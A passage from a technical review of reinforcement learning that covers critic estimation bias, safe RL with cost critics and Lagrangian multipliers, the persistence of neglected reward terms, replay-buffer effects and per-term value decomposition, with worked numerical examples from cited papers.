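| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 |
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 |

On HalfCheetah the minimum did not help, and adding it alone to a retuned DDPG lowered the return from 8,401 to 6,470. The results on the other three tasks supported using it, and it became the most common remedy for overestimation in off-policy agents.

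Taking the minimum of the critics' estimates can also hide small reward terms. It lowers noisy estimates more than precise ones, which Fujimoto and colleagues counted as an advantage because it steers the actor towards states with reliable values. But the noise may have nothing to do with the reward term that separates two actions. Suppose one action saves 0.05 points of energy, and the critics' errors in estimating progress have a standard deviation of 0.3 for that action and 0.1 for the more familiar, wasteful one. The minimum lowers the two estimates by about 0.17 and 0.06 on average, so the wasteful action comes out about 0.06 points ahead.

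### When the cost has its own critic

Many safety researchers keep the cost out of the reward and set a limit on it instead. The agent maximises its reward subject to the condition that the expected discounted cost, $Q_c$, stays at or below a threshold $d$. The common primal-dual approach turns this into

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[Q_r(s,a)-\lambda\,(Q_c(s,a)-d)\big]$$

where $Q_r$ is the Q-value for reward, from a separate critic. The multiplier $\lambda$ is the weight on the cost, and training adjusts it: up when the estimated cost exceeds the threshold, down when the estimate is below it. The cost is in effect a reward term with a minus sign and a moving weight.

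Since the actor now looks for low cost estimates, the inequality from before reverses. The lowest of several noisy estimates is too low on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_a\,(Q_c(s,a)+\epsilon_a)\big]\;\le\;\min_a Q_c(s,a)$$

This bias depends on the multiplier $\lambda$, which sets how heavily the actor weighs cost against reward. Suppose again that two actions are equally good, and that the reward and cost estimates both have errors of standard deviation 0.3. The critic then underestimates the chosen action's cost by about 0.02 with $\lambda = 0.1$, 0.12 with $\lambda = 1$ and 0.17 with $\lambda = 10$. At a low multiplier the actor chooses mostly by reward, so errors in the cost hardly influence the choice. A higher multiplier makes the actor more responsive to the cost, but also to errors in the cost estimate.

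A critic error that is the same for all actions is harmless when the weights are fixed, but it does harm here because the multiplier depends on the absolute level of the cost. Say the limit is 10 and the policy's true cost is 12, but the critic estimates 9. The multiplier should rise, but it falls, so the next policy is trained with even less weight on the cost. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason cost estimates must be more accurate than reward estimates, which can be far off and still useful if they rank the actions correctly.

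Reusing TD3's minimum for the cost critic would make things worse. The lower of two reward estimates is the cautious one, but the lower of two cost estimates is the reckless one. With an error of standard deviation 0.3 and two equally costly actions, a single critic underestimates the chosen action's cost by 0.17 on average. Taking the lower of two independent critics increases this to 0.25, whereas taking the higher gives an overestimate of about 0.08. (If the cost is stored as a negative reward the minimum is the cautious choice again. With several value estimates there is also the question of whether to take the minimum of each term or of their sum.)

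Taking the higher of two cost critics' estimates helps in practice, though less than this arithmetic suggests. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, tried it on two navigation tasks and found that it reduced the underestimation but didn't eliminate it. They attributed the remainder to correlation between the two networks.

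They also measured the bias in two methods that learn from fresh data collected by the current policy instead of from a replay buffer. CPO limits how far each update can change the policy, and PID Lagrangian steadies the multiplier with a feedback controller. To approximate the true cost, they ran the current policy for 1,000 episodes. Both methods consistently underestimated that cost in all the environments they plotted. Off-policy learning probably worsens the underestimation, but the selection effect doesn't depend on it.

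### Adding a margin for uncertainty

Wu and colleagues began with SAC-Lagrangian, which adds a cost critic and a multiplier to SAC. On two example tasks, they compared the critic's cost estimates during training with the average discounted cost over 100 test episodes. The critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policy often exceeded the cost limit. They showed these results in learning curves and gave no single figure for the gap.

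They replaced the cost estimate with an approximate upper bound. Their agent trains $E$ cost critics on the same data from different starting weights, and uses

$$\hat Q_c^{\text{UCB}}(s,a)=\text{mean}_i\,\hat Q_c^i(s,a)+k\cdot\text{SD}_i\,\hat Q_c^i(s,a)$$

If four critics estimate 8, 9, 11 and 12, their mean is 10 and their standard deviation is about 1.58. The bound is the mean plus $k$ standard deviations, which is 10.8 with $k = 0.5$ and 13.2 with $k = 2$. If the limit is 11, the action passes only with $k = 0.5$. Wu and colleagues used four critics for simulated walking robots and six for navigation tasks, with $k = 0.5$ in nearly every case.

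This margin protects against errors when the critics' estimates differ. If none of the critics has been trained on a collision, all of them may estimate a cost close to zero, and the standard deviation then adds almost nothing. Something similar may have happened in PointButton2, a navigation task in which a robot has to press the right button while avoiding obstacles. Early in training on this task, the upper bound did not overestimate the cost, and Wu and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of cost signals.

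The margin also rules out some policies that are in fact safe. Wu and colleagues therefore added what they call local policy convexification, a quadratic penalty on the distance between the estimated cost and the limit. Its effect on the actor is to replace the multiplier with

$$\tilde\lambda=\max\{0,\;\lambda-\eta\,(d-\mathbb{E}[\hat Q_c^{\text{UCB}}])\}$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 5$, $\eta = 10$ and a limit of 10, an estimated cost of 10.3 raises the effective multiplier to 8 immediately, and an estimate of 9.7 lowers it to 2. The ordinary multiplier would take many updates to move that far, by which time the policy might have overshot. With a large enough $\eta$, the objective is well-behaved near a policy that just meets the limit, and the agent oscillates less around it. It then collects more data from one region, the critics come to agree there,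 and the margin shrinks by itself.

The combined method, CAL (Conservative Augmented Lagrangian), learned faster than the other off-policy methods and came close to the reward of the best on-policy methods with far fewer samples. Part of this speed could have come from making 20 updates per environment step on most tasks, more than its rivals made by default. To test this, Wu and colleagues gave the off-policy rivals more updates on two tasks, which improved their rewards but not their compliance with the limit.

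Removing the margin ($k = 0$) led to many more violations, and on two navigation tasks the agent never found a policy that met the limit. Removing the quadratic penalty made performance oscillate severely.

CAL was also tested on a live advertising platform with 47,244 advertisers. The agent maximised payments subject to each advertiser's target return, and could update its policy only once a week. In the fourth week, CAL brought in 2.4 times the payments of the next-best method. Its violation rate was 17.3%, compared with 19.5%, so the constraint was still far from satisfied.

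### Raising the cost where danger has occurred before

A margin based on disagreement treats every uncertain place alike. MICE (Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation), the method of Gao and colleagues, raises the estimate only near states where the agent has already incurred a cost. It stores those states in compressed form and gives each new state $s$ an extra cost that depends on its distance from the ten nearest stored ones:

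$$c^I(s)=\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{10}\frac{\xi}{l_j^2+\xi}}\,,\qquad \xi=0.001$$

where $l_j$ is the distance to the $j$-th neighbour. If all ten neighbours coincide with the new state the extra cost is about 3.2. At a distance of 0.1 it is 0.95 and at a distance of 1 only 0.1 (the method then normalises these values). The critic's target becomes the real cost plus $\beta c^I$ plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The factor $\beta$ rises when the critic has been underestimating and falls when it has been overestimating, and it also decays over time so that the critic can settle on the true cost.

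To set $\beta$, the agent has to know how wrong the critic is. Gao and colleagues estimated this from the costs along freshly sampled trajectories, which suits the on-policy methods they built on. An off-policy agent's stored trajectories mostly come from older policies, so the same correction would need extra test episodes or a less direct estimate.

Over ten million steps on each of eight tasks, MICE violated the limits much less than the methods it was compared with, its reward was similar or better, and its estimation error moved towards zero. Gao and colleagues also tried replacing the memory-based cost with fixed amounts of 3, 5 and 15. All three led to worse policies, and adding 5 produced more violations than adding 3, so a higher cost estimate doesn't guarantee safer behaviour. Adding a constant everywhere mostly doesn't change which action looks best, but the memory can because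 it adds cost near known hazards.

### What caution costs

A cautious cost estimate can reduce the agent's reward. Suppose the cost limit is 10, and the best policy has a true cost of 9.5 and earns 100 points, while another has a true cost of 7 and earns 80. Adding a margin of 1 to both cost estimates excludes the better policy, so the agent loses 20 points even though both policies are safe. Wu and colleagues saw this in their ablation, where raising $k$ generally reduced costs but an overly large $k$ limited the reward.

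*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) presents COX-Q, an algorithm meant to keep estimates cautious without making the agent overly conservative. Each critic predicts a distribution of future reward or cost as a list of quantiles, which are values at evenly spaced ranks from lowest to highest. The algorithm pools the quantiles from all critics, then drops some of the highest for reward and some of the lowest for cost. For instance, if two critics predict costs of 0, 0, 1, 2, 7 and 0, 1, 1, 3, 8, the pooled average is 2.3, and dropping the two lowest values raises it to about 2.9.

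COX-Q handles exploration separately. While collecting data, the agent shifts its actions towards those with optimistic reward estimates. If the estimated cost is already over the limit, COX-Q looks for a direction that neither lowers the estimated reward nor raises the estimated cost. If the estimated cost is below the limit, COX-Q shortens the step so that the predicted cost won't exceed it. For example, if the estimated cost is 8, the limit is 10 and the cost rises by 4 per unit of movement, the agent can move at most half a unit. This requires a decent cost critic, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that COX-Q doesn't control exploration effectively early on, when the cost estimates are unreliable.

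Li and colleagues' driving experiment shows excessive caution most clearly. An agent drove through three simulated scenarios, with a penalty for collisions, leaving the road and serious traffic violations. An episode timed out if the car hadn't reached its goal within 60 seconds. The table lists collisions and timeouts in 2,000 test episodes. ORAC is an earlier optimistic exploration method, which Li and colleagues combined with their own type of critic.

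| Agent | Overtaking: collisions / timeouts | Intersection: collisions / timeouts | T-junction: collisions / timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 194 / 2 | 33 / 0 | 55 / 0 |
| CAL | 186 / 1 | 23 / 1 | 36 / 17 |
| ORAC with quantile critics | 97 / 887 | 18 / 12 | 28 / 86 |
| COX-Q | 99 / 0 | 12 / 0 | 21 / 5 |

In the overtaking task, ORAC and COX-Q collided about equally often, but ORAC failed to finish in 44% of episodes, which collision counts alone would not show. COX-Q had better test results than CAL but more unsafe events during training in all three scenarios, for example 1,123 against 739 at the intersection. Each agent was trained only once because training took so long, so a difference as small as 97 against 99 is not meaningful. CAL also ran with one update per step instead of its usual 20.

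The method worked less well on the navigation tasks, where costs are rare. Li and colleagues found that dropping many quantiles could suppress learning, so they kept the pooling but turned off the truncation, and used an average over the worst predicted costs as a cautious bound. Early in training, the critics still underestimated the cost, and the agent exceeded its cost limit. The special exploration rule made little difference because reward and cost conflicted in fewer than 10% of cases during the first 200,000 steps. Li and colleagues concluded that underestimation, rather than exploration, is the main bottleneck when costs are sparse.

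### Less noise or a better correction?

All these corrections offset the overestimate without reducing the critic's noise. Reducing the noise would shrink the bias itself, because the bias is proportional to $\sigma$. In the example with the collision penalty and the energy cost, halving the error in the collision estimate from 0.3 to 0.15 would reduce the total overestimate from 0.18 to 0.10 without any pessimism.

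In *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024) found strong support for this approach. They built 64 versions of SAC by combining three kinds of intervention. The first kind targets bias and includes clipped double Q-learning and two methods that adjust the degree of pessimism during training. The second kind consists of general techniques for stabilising neural networks, such as layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a layer to a standard range, and spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can amplify changes in its input. The third kind is meant to keep a network able to learn, for example by periodically resetting all its parameters. They ran the versions on 14 tasks with ten random seeds each, at both 2 and 16 updates per environment step.

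Layer normalisation reduced overestimation more than the methods designed to do so. Agents that already used network stabilisation or resets often did worse when a bias correction was added, and replacing clipped double Q-learning with general stabilisation significantly improved performance. Overestimation was still strongly associated with poor performance, but the standard correction was often a worse way to deal with it than general stabilisation, presumably because a stabilised critic has less bias to correct and the remaining pessimism only hinders learning.

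The ranking of techniques depended on the task, though. Layer normalisation was essential for making a simulated dog walk and run, but it did very poorly on a set of robot-arm tasks, where spectral normalisation worked better. One of the adjustable pessimism methods did well on the walking tasks. Resets were the most reliable intervention at 16 updates per step, but they are less attractive for a robot that has to stay safe while it learns, because the policy has to relearn to act safely after each reset.

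Nauman and colleagues tested agents with ordinary rewards and no cost critics, so their result doesn't establish what works for safety costs. In the COX-Q experiments, Li and colleagues switched off truncation on the navigation tasks, and their critics' bias still converged to zero. They credited the pooled quantiles, which steady the critic's gradients. But the agent also kept its cautious bound on the cost, so the experiment doesn't show that steadier critics would be enough on their own.

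Neither approach supplies missing data, so even a stable network trained on very few collisions will reliably predict a cost near zero. For sparse costs, Li and colleagues suggest changing which stored transitions the critic learns from.

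## How can a neglected term stay neglected as training goes on?

An agent fills its own replay buffer, so the data that could correct the critic depend on the policy the critic helped to train. Fujimoto and colleagues warned in 2018 that this can create a feedback loop, in which a poor critic rates a poor action highly and the next update makes the actor favour that action even more. Overrating tends to correct itself because the agent tries the action, earns less than the critic predicted, and learns from the difference. But the agent avoids actions the critic underrates, so it doesn't collect the data that would correct those ratings.

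Suppose a wasteful action is worth 1.00 and an economical one 1.05, and the agent always takes the action with the higher estimate. If it overrates the economical action by 0.3, at 1.35, it takes that action and the estimate falls to 1.05, which is still the higher of the two. If it overrates the wasteful action by 0.3, at 1.30, it takes that action until the estimate drops below 1.05, and then switches. But if it underrates the economical action by 0.3, at 0.75, it keeps taking the wasteful one and never corrects the underestimate.

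A term can stay neglected because the critic is wrong about something else. The walking robot with an energy weight of 0.1 falls a lot early in training. If most of the small torques in its buffer come from those falls, the critic may learn that small torques lead to falling. Later the robot finds a stable gait with torques of 0.6, and could move from there to the gentler gait, which is worth 12 points more. But the critic still predicts that small torques will end in a fall, so the actor keeps its torques at 0.6 and the buffer gets no examples of gentle walking. The agent neglects energy even though the critic may have estimated the energy penalty perfectly and been wrong only about the risk of falling.

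Random exploration is of limited help. TD3 usually adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each torque. In any one step, this noise has about a one-in-seven-billion chance of weakening all six torques by at least 0.2, and a typical training run lasts only a few million steps. Smaller reductions are common, and the actor might gradually reduce its torques from 0.6. But each small reduction lowers the torque penalty so little in a single step that the critic's error can easily hide the difference.

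When an agent overestimates a penalty, such as the one for collisions, the error lasts because the agent avoids the experience that would correct it. The agent then neglects the reward terms that the avoided action would have served, such as progress. In an extreme case, a robot that falls whenever it tries to walk may learn to stand still. If an agent underestimates the penalty instead, it will take risks, collide and correct its estimate, though this can take hundreds of tries if collisions are rare.

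### Pessimism and missing data

The standard remedy for overestimation, which is to use the lower of two critics' estimates, can make this loop harder to escape. The lower estimate equals the mean of the two minus their standard deviation, so actions the critics disagree about are marked down. The critics are likely to disagree about actions they have little data on. The agent then avoids those actions, so the disagreement remains. *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Loftin et al., 2019) calls this problem "pessimistic underexploration".

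In SAC, the actor also learns how widely to spread its actions, and it narrows the spread around a peak in the critic's estimate. If the peak is an error, the agent needs to try actions further away to discover this, but it rarely does because the spread is narrow. Ciosek and colleagues plotted the critic's estimates in six randomly chosen states from SAC agents learning to control Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. One of the plots showed this pattern, which is enough to show that the problem occurs in practice, but not how often.

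Optimistic Actor-Critic (OAC) trains on the pessimistic estimate but explores with an optimistic one, the mean of the critics' estimates plus several standard deviations. If the two critics estimate 10 and 12, the pessimistic value is 10 and the optimistic value, with the OAC paper's tuned multiplier of 4.66, is about 15.7. The agent is then drawn to actions that look good only because the critics disagree, and the resulting data correct the critics. A limit on how far exploration may stray from the trained policy keeps the agent from trying very bad actions. OAC learned faster than the best earlier methods on Humanoid, a difficult simulated walking task.

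Later work made the degree of pessimism adjustable. *Improving Actor-Critic Training with Steerable Action-Value Approximation Errors* (2024) sets it separately for the actor and the critic. *A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic* (2024) argues that pessimism helps while the critic overestimates and harms once the critic underestimates, so it tunes the degree of pessimism on transitions held back from training. Both methods adjust the estimate of the total reward. If the critic overestimates one term and underestimates another, a single adjustment can't fix both errors.

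### Learning one thing at a time

Reward terms can also hold each other back by competing for a network's shared parameters. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) describes how such competition can force an agent to learn things one after another when learning them together would be faster. The analysis covers any objective that is a sum of components, such as a game with several rooms or opponents. It assumes that an update improving one component makes another worse, which is called negative interference, and that the agent learns more slowly about a component when it performs badly on it.

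Schaul and colleagues' simplest example has two situations and two actions. Action 1 earns a reward of 1 in situation 1, action 2 earns a reward of 1 in situation 2, and the other choices earn nothing. The policy has one parameter for each situation and a shared parameter that, when raised, makes action 1 more likely in both. Learning about situation 1 raises the shared parameter, while learning about situation 2 lowers it. They measured the interference as the cosine similarity between the gradients from the two situations, which is always −0.5 in this example (0 would mean no interference, and −1 would mean direct opposition).

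Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the probabilities of choosing correctly in the two situations, and write $g_k = J_k(1-J_k)$. When the agent learns from its own choices, the probabilities change at the rates

$$\dot J_1 = 2g_1^2 - g_1 g_2,\qquad \dot J_2 = 2g_2^2 - g_1 g_2$$

If $J_1$ is 0.1 and $J_2$ is 0.3, then $\dot J_1$ is about −0.003 and $\dot J_2$ is about 0.069, so the agent gets worse at situation 1 even though it is training on both situations. Schaul and colleagues call this winner-take-all, meaning that one component improves while all the others stall or decline. About 59% of runs that start with both probabilities near zero begin in a winner-take-all region, assuming the angle that represents the ratio between the two probabilities is uniformly distributed.

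The interference fades once the agent has nearly mastered situation 2, but by then it rarely makes the right choice in situation 1. It therefore has few successes to learn from, and its total performance plateaus. At $J_1 = 0.05$ and $J_2 = 0.95$, the total improves 28 times more slowly than when both are 0.5. In simulations that started with a total of 0.2, half of the runs hit a plateau flat enough to make learning about ten times slower than necessary. With eight situations and eight actions, the agent typically learned about three situations, stalled, and then learned the rest one at a time, with each plateau lasting exponentially longer than the last. Deeper or wider networks didn't change the pattern.

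Removing either condition removes the problem. In the tabular version, which has no shared parameter, the winner-take-all regions disappear and few runs hit a plateau. In the supervised version, the agent is shown the right action instead of having to try it first. The interference is still −0.5, but the strength of the learning signal is proportional to $1-J_k$ instead of $J_k(1-J_k)$. This makes the signal a hundred times stronger at $J_k = 0.01$, and no runs hit a plateau.

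This theory fits some reward terms better than others. The walker's energy cost applies at every step, so even a wasteful robot gets plenty of information about it. A bonus for opening a door fits better, because a robot that never opens the door never receives the bonus. A plateau also only delays learning, although a term will look permanently neglected if training stops too soon. In the example, situation 2 stops dominating once the agent has mastered it. A robot that can always run a little faster never reaches that point, so progress might dominate for much longer.

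The example also has no critic. The agent learns directly from its rewards, and the calculation uses the exact average update, so errors in estimated values don't cause the stall. Strictly, then, the stall isn't reward-term neglect. Schaul and colleagues argued that parts of a task can also compete over where a network's value estimates are accurate. They added that bootstrapping may favour states whose successors already have good estimates. Both effects would make critic error persist, but the paper's experiments don't test for them. The remedies they listed include a separate network for each component and methods that remove conflicts between gradients.

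### Does replay break the link?

Schaul and colleagues made their claim about on-policy agents, which learn only from what the current policy does. An off-policy agent can escape a plateau because its training data can contain good actions that the current policy rarely takes. As an illustration, they mixed 10% random actions into the data. If the current policy picks the right one of two actions 1% of the time, the mixture contains it 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9% of the time, so the agent learns from it about six times as often. When behaviour was entirely random, the plateaus vanished. Off-policy learning has a reputation for causing instability, and this benefit surprised some of them.

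The actions in a replay buffer are less varied than random ones, especially with six continuous torques, because they come from earlier policies plus a little noise. If the robot walked gently for a while and then began walking less gently, the buffer can keep supplying the gentle steps until it discards them. A buffer of a million transitions discards each one a million steps after it was collected. If no earlier policy walked gently, the buffer has no gentle steps to supply. Off-policy learning therefore makes the training data depend less on the current policy, but how much less depends on what is in the buffer.

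Recent experiments with language models support the on-policy claim. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 256 hard maths problems, with or without 256 easier ones that it could already solve about 30% of the time. Adding the easier problems sped up early progress on the hard ones, but performance on them then levelled off lower than when the model trained on the hard problems alone. Adding problems it could solve 60% of the time did more harm. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) found that training improved a model's accuracy on single attempts but narrowed the range of problems it could solve. After about 300 training steps, the model was less likely than the untrained model to get at least one correct answer in 256 attempts. The paper traces this to winner-take-all learning caused by on-policy sampling. Both papers compare maths problems,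 not reward terms, and their training method has neither a critic nor a replay buffer.

### Early experience is replayed most

A replay buffer can create a different source of persistence. Kang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control*, showed that drawing uniformly from a growing buffer replays early transitions most often. When the buffer holds $i$ transitions, each has a chance of $1/i$ of being picked in a single draw. If the agent makes $\beta$ draws per environment step, the expected number of times it draws transition $t$ in a run of $N$ steps is

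$$\mathbb{E}[n_t]=\beta\sum_{i=t}^{N}\frac{1}{i}\approx\beta\ln\frac{N}{t}$$

The approximation holds when $t$ is large. In a run of a million steps with one batch of 256 per step, the agent draws the first transition about 3,700 times, the halfway transition 177 times, and the transition at step 900,000 27 times. The earliest tenth of the transitions gets a third of all draws, and the latest tenth gets half a percent.

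These totals overstate the imbalance in one respect, because every stored transition is equally likely to be drawn at any moment. Late transitions have lower totals only because they have been stored for less time. The imbalance matters if early training has a lasting effect on the network. Researchers call such overfitting to early data "primacy bias". The proof also assumes that the buffer never discards anything. Once a full buffer starts replacing old transitions, each new transition that stays until it is replaced gets the same expected number of draws.

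Kang and colleagues looked for this bias in SAC agents that made ten updates per step. The critic's loss on recent transitions rose during training, even when they reset the networks several times. After each reset, the networks train on the same buffer again. Compared with resets alone, drawing old transitions less often and enlarging the critic during training raised the final score by 53% on a humanoid walking task and 27% on HalfCheetah. The two changes were tested together, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the sampling.

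Terms that rarely matter early in training may be at risk of neglect, though this is an inference, since the paper doesn't discuss reward terms. Suppose the robot walks well enough to meet obstacles only after step 800,000 of a million. The transitions from then on make up a fifth of the final buffer but only 2% of all draws over training. During the last 200,000 steps, they average about 11% of draws. The critic has to learn the collision term from this small share, after hundreds of thousands of updates on data without collisions. Similarly, if a robot falls constantly at first, its critic will train on those falls many times, which could prolong its error of treating small torques as dangerous. A direct test would be needed to show whether either effect is large enough to cause neglect.

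### When the terms are not simply added

Some agents estimate the future total of each objective separately and then combine the estimates with a non-linear rule, such as choosing the plan that collects the most treasure within a time limit. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues found in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that such agents can keep choosing the wrong action even when their estimates are accurate, a problem they named value function interference.

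In their example there are three objectives, and the usefulness of an outcome is

$$U = 2r_1 - r_2 r_3$$

One action gives (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability. Either way, $U$ is 14 − 5 = 9. Another action always gives (8, −3, −3), for which $U$ is 16 − 9 = 7. The agent, however, stores the average of each objective. For the better action, that average is (7, −3, −3), which has a usefulness of only 5, so the agent chooses the worse one. (This is a mistake only if the designer cares about the result of each episode. If the average outcome is what matters, the agent's choice is right.)

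Vamplew and colleagues ran 100 trials of 500 episodes for each combination of settings. With learning rates of 0.7 or less, all but one trial ended with the wrong action. Trials with higher rates sometimes succeeded because the estimate stays close to the latest outcome instead of settling at the average. More data and more careful averaging therefore make this error more likely to persist.

The randomness can also come from the agent's own behaviour. In another version, nothing in the environment is random, but the better first action leads to a state with two equally useful options, (7, −1, −5) and (7, −5, −1). If the agent picks between them at random, its estimate for the first action again drifts towards (7, −3, −3), and it learns to avoid that action. Always breaking the tie the same way lowered the share of trials that ended with the wrong policy by nearly 30 percentage points. Some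 trials still failed, probably because the option the agent ranks highest also changes during learning. Vamplew and colleagues expect these changes to be more frequent with neural networks, whose estimates are noisy, though their experiments used a separate stored value for each state and action.

They also tested how overestimation affects an agent's choice among ten options, each giving a submarine a different trade-off between treasure and time. Adding the same error to every estimate never changed the choice of an agent that used a weighted sum. An agent with a time threshold often chose wrongly at even the smallest error they tried, and almost always did when the error was large. When the errors differed between options, the weighted-sum agent also made mistakes, but fewer than the threshold agent.

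A composite reward avoids value function interference because it is a weighted sum. If the usefulness in the example were $2r_1 + r_2 + r_3$, both outcomes of the first action would score 8, and so would their average. This linearity also lets a Q-value split into term Q-values. A weighted sum is still subject to uneven overestimation, as is any rule that compares noisy estimates.

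## Does it help to learn a separate value for each reward term?

An agent can learn a separate value estimate for each reward term and add the estimates when it needs a total. Each term then has its own loss, so large terms can't crowd out small ones. The idea predates deep reinforcement learning. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) built an agent out of subagents, each with its own reward term and learning process. Every subagent supplies a Q-value for each available action, and a central arbitrator picks the action with the highest total Q-value. Russell and Zimdars found that the agent reaches the best overall policy if the subagents learn with the Sarsa rule, but not if they use Q-learning.

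### When each critic looks ahead for itself

The difference lies in the next action that each rule uses in its target. With Q-learning, the critic for term $i$ learns from

$$y_i=r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_i(s',a')$$

Each critic takes the maximum over its own term's estimates, so it learns how much of that term the agent could collect by pursuing nothing else. Different critics' estimates may therefore depend on futures that cannot happen together.

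Suppose a robot earns points for picking up parcels and for charging its battery. It can enter a room with a parcel worth 10 points at one end and a charger worth 9 at the other, where reaching either one ends the episode. Or it can take a corridor in which it passes a smaller parcel and a weaker charger, worth 6 points each. Without discounting, the values are:

| First move | Parcel value | Charger value | Sum |
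|---|---|---|---|
| Room, each critic looking ahead for itself | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| Room, both critics following the robot's real policy | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Corridor | 6 | 6 | 12 |

With separate Q-learning the robot enters the room, where it can earn only 10 points, and misses the 12 in the corridor. This mistake involves no noise and no function approximation, so more data won't correct it. For weights that aren't negative, the separate maxima can never add up to less than the best achievable total:

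$$\sum_i w_i\max_\pi Q_i^\pi(s,a)\;\ge\;\max_\pi\sum_i w_iQ_i^\pi(s,a)$$

The excess is largest where the terms call for different actions.

The problem gets worse if the robot can also wait. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the parcel critic's value for waiting in the room is 9.9, since the parcel will still be there, and the charger critic's is 8.91. These add up to 18.8, while taking the parcel scores 10, so the robot waits forever and earns nothing. Fatemi and Tavakoli trace the formal analysis of this problem, known as the attractor phenomenon, to work from 2017.

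Learning a separate value for a penalty can make the penalty almost disappear from the Q-value, even with perfect learning, if its critic uses its own maximum. Suppose a car runs a 0.1% risk of a 100-point collision at every step because it is also trying to make progress. If driving continues after a collision, the expected penalty is about 10 points of Q-value at $\gamma = 0.99$. A collision critic with its own maximum gives an estimate of only about 0.1, because it counts the risk of the current step as if the car would drive with perfect caution afterward.

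Sarsa replaces the maximum with the action $a'$ that the whole agent takes next:

$$y_i=r_i+\gamma\,Q_i(s',a')$$

All critics then evaluate the same policy, so their values add up correctly and the robot chooses the corridor. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that this can fail if each learner sees only part of the state, because it then can't estimate the shared policy accurately. For example, a parcel critic that observes only the distance to the parcel can't predict whether a low battery will send the robot the other way.

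### An architecture that accepts the flaw

van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, used separate maxima knowingly. They acknowledged that the sum generally doesn't lead to the best policy, but argued that a target the network can learn may serve better than a correct one it can't. One reward term often depends on only a few features of the state, which makes its value a simpler function to learn than the value of everything at once. Their Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) is a network with one output, or head, for each term.

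They also tried a target in which every head averages over all next actions instead of taking the maximum. All the heads then evaluate the same random policy, so their values add up to that policy's true value. In the parcel example, this puts the room at (10 + 9)/2 = 9.5 and the corridor at 12, so the robot chooses correctly. If the large parcel were worth 14 points, the room would be the better choice, but its value under the random policy would be only 11.5, so the robot would still choose the corridor.

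In the first experiment, an agent had to collect five fruits on a 10 × 10 grid with ten possible fruit locations. HRA gave each location its own head. The comparison agent, DQN, used the same network but applied the loss to the sum of the heads. HRA learned clearly better, and did best with the random-policy target. Giving each head only the agent's position and its own fruit improved HRA further, but the same restriction made DQN worse. This is good evidence that separate losses can help by themselves, although the reward terms in this task were equally large, so none was at risk of being neglected because others were larger.

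On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, HRA scored 25,304 points from the standard start, compared with 15,693 for a human baseline and 6,673 for the best earlier method. This version relied heavily on knowledge of the game. It extracted object positions from the screen and used tables instead of a neural network to store nearly 1,800 small learned value functions, each for reaching one location. An established deep-learning agent given the object positions scored 2,423, so that input alone doesn't explain HRA's result. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning separate values.

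One failure during development shows that separate heads can still leave a term without effect. The agent multiplied its value for reaching an ordinary pellet by 10 and its value for reaching a ghost by −1,000. Its score rose quickly to about 10,000 points and then fell. van Seijen and colleagues examined the trajectories and found that the agent had trouble finishing levels because the ghost values outweighed the pellet values once only a few pellets remained. With these multipliers, a ghost location with a value of 0.01 cancels a pellet that the agent is about to eat. The location values also came from a random policy, which would presumably run into ghosts more often than a trained one, so they probably overstated the danger.

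They rescaled the combined value of everything that earns points to between 0 and 1, and reduced the ghost multiplier to −10. The last few pellets could then affect the choice of action as strongly as a full screen of them. But this also changed the trade-off between earning points and avoiding ghosts, because each pellet counted for more when fewer were left, so a designer who wants to keep the original weights needs a different solution.

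### One actor and several values

MacGlashan and colleagues brought value decomposition to actor-critic agents by giving the critic one output per reward term. They train each output with the ordinary critic update on its own term's reward, then add up the weighted outputs before updating the actor. This avoids the problem in the parcel example because the critic's target already uses an action from the current actor, which is trained to maximize the composite reward.

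SAC-D applies the recipe to SAC. The replay buffer stores a vector of rewards for each transition. For each next state $s'$ in a batch, the algorithm samples an action $a'$ from the actor and treats SAC's randomness bonus as an extra term with a weight of 1:

$$r_{m+1}=-\gamma\alpha\log\pi(a'|s')$$

where $\alpha$ is the temperature. SAC-D, like SAC, has two critics with slowly changing copies. The algorithm finds the copy $j$ with the lower weighted sum of outputs for $s'$ and $a'$, and takes every term's estimate from that copy:

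$$y_i=r_i+\gamma\,Q_i(s',a';\bar\theta_j)$$

Both critics then learn from these targets. The actor learns to choose actions for which the lower of the two critics' weighted sums is high, with the usual bonus for randomness.

The extra term needs a minus sign for the weighted targets to add up to SAC's own target, $r+\gamma(\min_j Q_j-\alpha\log\pi(a'|s'))$. The algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues printed lacks it, in both the preprint and the conference version. Suppose the walker's actor spreads its actions evenly over the whole range of all six torques. The probability density is then 1/64, whose logarithm is about −4.16. With a temperature of 0.2, the bonus should raise the target by 0.82 points, but the printed line lowers it by 0.82. A developer who copied that line would have a critic that penalises randomness and an actor update that rewards it. The omission is probably a printing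 error, since the surrounding text calls the term a bonus and the paper states SAC's target with the right sign.

### Two ways to take the lower estimate

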